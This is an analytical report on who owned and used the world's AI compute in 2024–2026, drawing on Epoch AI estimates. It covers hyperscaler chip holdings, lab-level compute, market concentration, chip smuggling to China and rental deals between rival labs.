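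Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2s is easier to believe, because its two large campuses have about a million. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus alone had about 700,000 at the end of 2025. The full 1.4 million would need around 1.2 gigawatts of IT power. Amazon gave this figure in February 2026, so its total at the end of December may have been slightly lower.

Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100 equivalents of training compute at the end of September 2025. It didn't explain how it converted its chips to H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI accepts the figure as given. Tesla runs most of its inference on chips inside its cars, which the estimates here don't include. Its reported training compute is under 1% of the world total, so an error in the figure would hardly change that total.

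### Google's lead comes from its TPUs

Google has far fewer Nvidia chips than Microsoft, but it also has its own TPUs, which led SemiAnalysis to call it "The Most Compute Rich Firm In The World" in late 2023. SemiAnalysis also expected Google and Microsoft to deploy far more compute than Amazon in 2024, which matches the later estimates.

For the end of 2024, the tally's range of 1–1.5 million H100e for Google includes Epoch AI's estimate of 1.36 million. This is partly luck. The tally started from Google's capital spending in one quarter, estimated how much went on servers, and subtracted Google's purchases from Nvidia. That left just under $4 billion for TPUs, about twice the Nvidia spending. The tally then assumed that a dollar bought as much compute in TPUs as in Nvidia chips.

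Broadcom's accounts suggest that Google spent only $7–7.5 billion on TPU chips in the whole of 2024. Its 8% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales would have cost about $9 billion. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs provided 916,000 H100e at the end of that year, and its Nvidia chips 433,000. The tally seems to have overestimated what Google spent on TPUs and underestimated how much compute it got for the money, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. (Some of the difference in spending arises because the tally's figure covers whole servers.)

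SemiAnalysis reported a gigawatt of power for Google's TPU data centres, but how much computing power that supports depends on which TPUs they use. It would be about 1 million H100e at the efficiency of Google's 2025 fleet, and about a third of that with TPUv4s alone. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2024 is therefore wide, at 678,000 to 1.25 million, and Google's lead over Microsoft at that point is well within the margin of error.

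Google's lead is much safer by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its share of the world's compute at roughly 25%. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to 3.73 million H100e (3.07–4.55 million) and its Nvidia chips to 1.23 million (0.95–1.58 million). If the TPU figure were at the bottom of its range, and Nvidia had sold enough extra chips to put Google's Nvidia total at the top of its range, Google would have 4.65 million. Microsoft depends more on Nvidia, so it would gain more from the extra sales, but it would still trail Google at about 4.3 million. Microsoft could overtake Google only if its share of Nvidia's sales were also higher than analysts think.

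### Oracle's uncertain million

Analysts have paid less attention to Oracle than to its larger rivals. The only unit count Epoch AI found for Oracle in 2024 is Omdia's estimate of 125,000 Hoppers, which implies that Oracle accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

For 2025, Epoch AI bases its estimates mainly on capital expenditure (capex). Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's total for the year. Spending alone would put Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales at about 6%. Epoch AI raises this to 7–8% because Oracle's capex should buy more chips per dollar than Meta's. Oracle leases its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment.

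The Stargate site at Abilene allows a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate of Oracle's share. The estimate implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September. It is plausible that about half of the chips Oracle bought went to its largest customer's largest project.

Chip counts estimated from reported spending can be too high. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene, but at under $50,000 per GPU, including networking, that many would cost about $20 billion. Epoch AI thinks the larger sum may cover an expansion or other equipment. Converting the full $40 billion into chips would have doubled the estimate for the site.

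### The forecasts for 2025

The LessWrong tally also looked a year ahead. For Microsoft, Google and Amazon, its author used reported GB200 orders, reduced by 15% to avoid counting chips delivered in 2024. The author assumed Meta would spend 80% as much as Microsoft, and expected Nvidia to make 5 million Blackwells and 2 million Hoppers in 2025. Counting each Blackwell as 2.2 H100s and dividing the Hoppers in the same proportions as the Blackwells gives the following totals.

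| End of 2025 | Implied by the tally's assumptions (million H100e) | Later estimate (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7–4.2 | 4.98 |
| Microsoft | 3.0–3.1 | 3.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.31 |
| xAI | 0.54–0.98 | 0.55 |

These are good forecasts for a year in which the world's stock of compute tripled. The large error is in the forecast for Google, and it comes from underestimating TPUs. The assumptions imply that Google would add about 0.9 million H100e of Nvidia chips, close to the later estimate of 0.8 million. But they include only 1.8 million H100e of new TPUs, compared with 2.8 million in Epoch AI's figures.

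The tally probably underestimated Amazon's own chips too. Its assumptions imply that Amazon added about 0.8 million H100e of Nvidia chips, which looks right, and under 0.3 million of its own, but Trainium2 probably added about 0.7 million. Other forecasters also had little information. Epoch AI left Trainium out of its 2024 estimate because it saw no public evidence of large-scale deployment. Outsiders can use Nvidia's accounts and reports of orders to estimate its customers' purchases, but Amazon's in-house programme could grow very large before they had a figure for it.

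xAI's result came out near the bottom of the range for the wrong reasons. Elon Musk had said xAI would have a cluster of 300,000 Blackwells running in the summer of 2025, and the tally allowed for 200,000–400,000 by December. xAI had about 140,000. It had also doubled its number of Hoppers to 200,000, which the tally hadn't assumed.

The forecast for Nvidia's total was much too high. It implied 5 million Blackwells and 2 million Hoppers, or 13 million H100e, in a single year, which is about as much as Epoch AI thinks Nvidia had sold in total by the end of 2025. Most of this error did not carry over to the forecasts for individual companies because those came from reported orders.

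### The world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two. The total excludes chips that Nvidia had not yet sold or delivered. Nvidia's whole inventory, including these chips, was worth $21 billion at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI.

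In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a lower total of over 15 million. That figure comes from the same Epoch AI sales data, but probably only covers sales through September 2025, when the cumulative total was about 16 million.

Growth in the compute sold each quarter has slowed since the first rush for H100s. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales of compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any further slowdown could also be temporary, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by July.

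The world's stock of AI chips probably doubled in the first nine months of 2026, to around 40 million H100e. Epoch AI's recent updates give growth rates for 2026 but no new cumulative total, so this estimate rests on two calculations. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e, and if quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the total would have reached about 39 million by the end of September 2026. Multiplying the September 2025 total of 16 million by the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported in November gives about 42 million.

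TPUs contributed much of that. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100e. That is more than half of the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025, although Google is no longer the only buyer. xAI's two Colossus sites had reached about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, according to Epoch AI, two and a half times their total the previous December.

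## Who can use the chips, and how concentrated is control of them?

At the end of 2025 Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI could use, but Google DeepMind probably had slightly less than OpenAI because it gets only some of Google's chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading labs had available for research, training and inference. xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

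| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

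The documentation for these estimates gives a slightly higher 2025 figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e, but this doesn't change the ranking. Together the five labs had about 6.1 million H100e, roughly four times as much as a year earlier, while the world's stock tripled.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranked first. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly log-normal, OpenAI had about a 60% chance of being ahead. Epoch AI is much surer about Anthropic, which it thinks was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI".

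### How Google and Meta divide their chips

Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. The Cloud half includes most business use of Google's Gemini models, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. It therefore has to guess DeepMind's share of each half, and its middle guesses are 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other:

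0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind would have matched OpenAI if it had 51% of Google's running chips. Epoch AI's estimate of that share is five percentage points away from 51%, with an interval of 32% to 67%, so either lab could have been ahead.

Some evidence supports each guess. Google trails Anthropic and OpenAI in sales to businesses, and Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100e for all its inference, so business use of Gemini is unlikely to have needed more than that. As for the other guess, Google's parent company Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of shared costs in 2025, mostly for AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, about $8 billion of it on compute. Google's compute is cheaper because it has its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so DeepMind could plausibly have had as much research compute as OpenAI. But Alphabet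 doesn't disclose how much of the $16.8 billion it spent on chips rather than salaries.

SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because it would leave only 10% of the fleet for advertising, search and the consumer version of Gemini combined. The two figures may measure different things, as Google hasn't explained whether its "half" refers to electrical power, money or computing speed.

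Epoch AI has even less evidence for Meta. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, which includes the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. But that spending also covers things other than AI, and Meta made the statement before its hiring spree for the new lab. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 put recommenders at 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis assigns the lab about half of the compute Meta added that year. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 52%, with an interval of 33–81% that it calls "vibe-sy". Meta's place in the ranking is more certain than this estimate, because the lab would have needed about 96% of Meta's running chips to match OpenAI.

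### OpenAI's figure for Anthropic

The estimate for Anthropic is based on an OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it had an incentive to understate the figure.

The memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at 74% of OpenAI's, but press reports put its 2025 cloud spending at only 42% of OpenAI's ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Anthropic's own accounts support the $6.8 billion figure. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports that its compute and infrastructure costs were 160% of revenue in 2025. On reported revenue of $4.5 billion, that is about $7.2 billion.

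Even so, 42% of OpenAI's compute, or about 730,000 H100e, would be too little. The two Amazon campuses that Anthropic is thought to use had around 670,000 alone, which would leave only 60,000 for all the TPUs and Nvidia chips that Anthropic also rents. Epoch AI suggests two likelier explanations, that Anthropic's capacity grew mainly late in the year and that it pays less per chip. The memo's figure is therefore probably more accurate than the one based on spending, and if OpenAI did understate Anthropic's compute, Anthropic had more than 1.19 million H100e. The mix of chips matters less, since raising Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

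### Concentration among owners

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first announced lower shares, about 60% rising to about two-thirds, because of a double count. Its *Changelog* (2026) explains that the data included Oracle's Nvidia chips both as Oracle's and under "Other", which added around 1 million H100e to the world total. Correcting this raises the hyperscalers' share from 68% to 71%.

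Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Epoch AI's data don't include this index, but the holdings of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI (in that order) are enough to calculate it for the end of 2025:

24.9² + 17.0² + 12.0² + 11.6² + 5.5² + 4.3² + 2.8² ≈ 1,244

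Other owners hold the remaining 22%. If none of them has more than 1% of the total, which is plausible, they would add at most about 20 points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites CoreWeave's claim that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. The rest includes Chinese companies and the national projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Most of these projects belong to companies rather than states, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

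An index of about 1,250 is moderate by American standards. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

However, those guidelines are meant for markets, and much of this compute isn't for rent. Without Meta, xAI, Chinese buyers and the half of Google's compute outside Google Cloud, the index is roughly 1,400, though that still counts every Microsoft and Amazon chip as available to customers. Microsoft also controls more chips than it owns. It was almost certainly the customer behind 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and counting that share of CoreWeave's chips as Microsoft's adds about 100 points to the original index.

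Counting only the five labs, by the compute they use, gives a concentration score of about 2,200. Most of that score comes from counting only five labs, since five labs of equal size would score 2,000.

### China's share

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, Chinese companies had bought just over 5% of the world's AI compute through official channels, including Huawei's chips. Only about 400,000 H100e of that came from Nvidia, and smugglers may well have brought in more than that.

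Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. The bottom of the range is close to what indictments and investigative reporting already document, so it would be right only if very little smuggling went unnoticed. In one case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting at least $500 million worth of servers, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. An earlier model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, summarised in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), had a proportionally wider range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone.

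Chinese companies held around 9% of the world's compute if the middle estimate of smuggled chips is included, and 13–14% if the highest is included. The highest figure is only slightly more than Amazon's share, and it is split among many companies. The hyperscalers' share is 71% in either case, because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came from smaller buyers' purchases.

Chinese companies can also use chips they don't own. Some rent American chips in data centres outside China, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a customer of Oracle. Ownership figures leave this use out, and a map of data centres wouldn't show who uses the chips either, since many of the largest AI systems, as Pilz and colleagues point out, are available remotely.

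### How much of the world's compute do the leading labs use?

The five labs' 6.1 million H100e was about 38% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, if chips take one quarter to install. If installation takes two quarters, Google's and Meta's labs would have had fewer chips, but the world total would also have been smaller, making the five labs' share about 47%. Both results are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026 that the five probably had less than half. Cloud companies' own services for running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add up to another 5% of the world total.

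Epoch AI doesn't break down the remainder, but suggests that it goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running models whose weights anyone can download, and AI for recommendations, video, biology and robotics. Control over how chips are used is therefore more dispersed than one might expect from the attention a few labs get.

That may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of running compute, and both were growing faster than the world's stock. If two labs' combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Anthropic's recent spending is consistent with rapid growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Nvidia told investors that one "AI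 research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting chips from its customers.

### Renting from rivals

If five companies own 71% of the world's compute, they could keep it for their own labs or choose which competitors get enough to compete. Concentration could also make oversight easier, since a government could reach most of the world's AI chips through five companies, all of them American. But owners don't necessarily know what their customers are computing, so oversight would have to include some requirement that they find out.

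Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers could ration compute. According to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors, shareholders and customers, and could "prioritize their own compute needs".

So far, though, owners have readily rented chips to rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone equaled nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Further deals brought the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

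Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, which suggests how scarce the chips are. SemiAnalysis surveys found that three-year rentals of GB200s and GB300s cost $3.30–3.96 an hour in August 2025, and rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026. Either SpaceX can charge more than twice the going rate or the contract covers more than those GPUs. An owner with spare capacity may have considerable power over price even if it refuses no customers.

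*Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that either side can also cancel the SpaceX rental agreements with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. The two agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or on contracts that can be terminated.

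Labs can protect themselves by using several suppliers. OpenAI added Google as a provider in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic has software that distributes its work among Trainiums, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so no single chip supplier can easily impose terms on it.

Anthropic has also started to order chips for itself. It placed $21 billion of TPUv7 orders with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom plans to supply 1 gigawatt during 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, they are equivalent to roughly 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic had in total in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* reports a larger second stage, which depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

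In April 2026 Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own these chips, but the stock-market filing describes something closer to long-term rental. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that other firms run. The first opened in 2026. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, Global Data Center Hub reports, while by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. (Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from $542 billion to $800 billion, partly because the filing's categories overlap.)

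Leasing directly makes Anthropic more independent of the cloud companies, but it owes more to its chip suppliers. Broadcom is lending it up to $42 billion at 9% interest to pay the rent on chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets. Statistics on ownership will also become harder to interpret, because a lab that leases chips for five years, in a building that nobody else uses, controls them in most of the ways that matter even if it doesn't own them.

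### Large fleets and small training runs

Even a perfect count of the chips available to a lab wouldn't show how much computing went into its models. Suppose Anthropic had used all of its estimated 1.19 million H100e for a single training run at the end of 2025, at the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% of the peak:

1.19 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second

At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.5 days. No lab would train this way, because its chips are of different kinds and in different places. But the Trainium2s at Amazon's Indiana campus alone could do the same work in just over six days.

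Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and said public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. A training run of that size would use less than 1% of the operations the end-of-2025 fleet could perform in a year.

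Much of the rest goes to experiments and serving users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the filing that Anthropic used most of its compute for research and development in the first half of 2026 and less than a third to serve customers. A lab with twice as many chips as its rival may therefore train models no larger than its rival's and run twice as many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.
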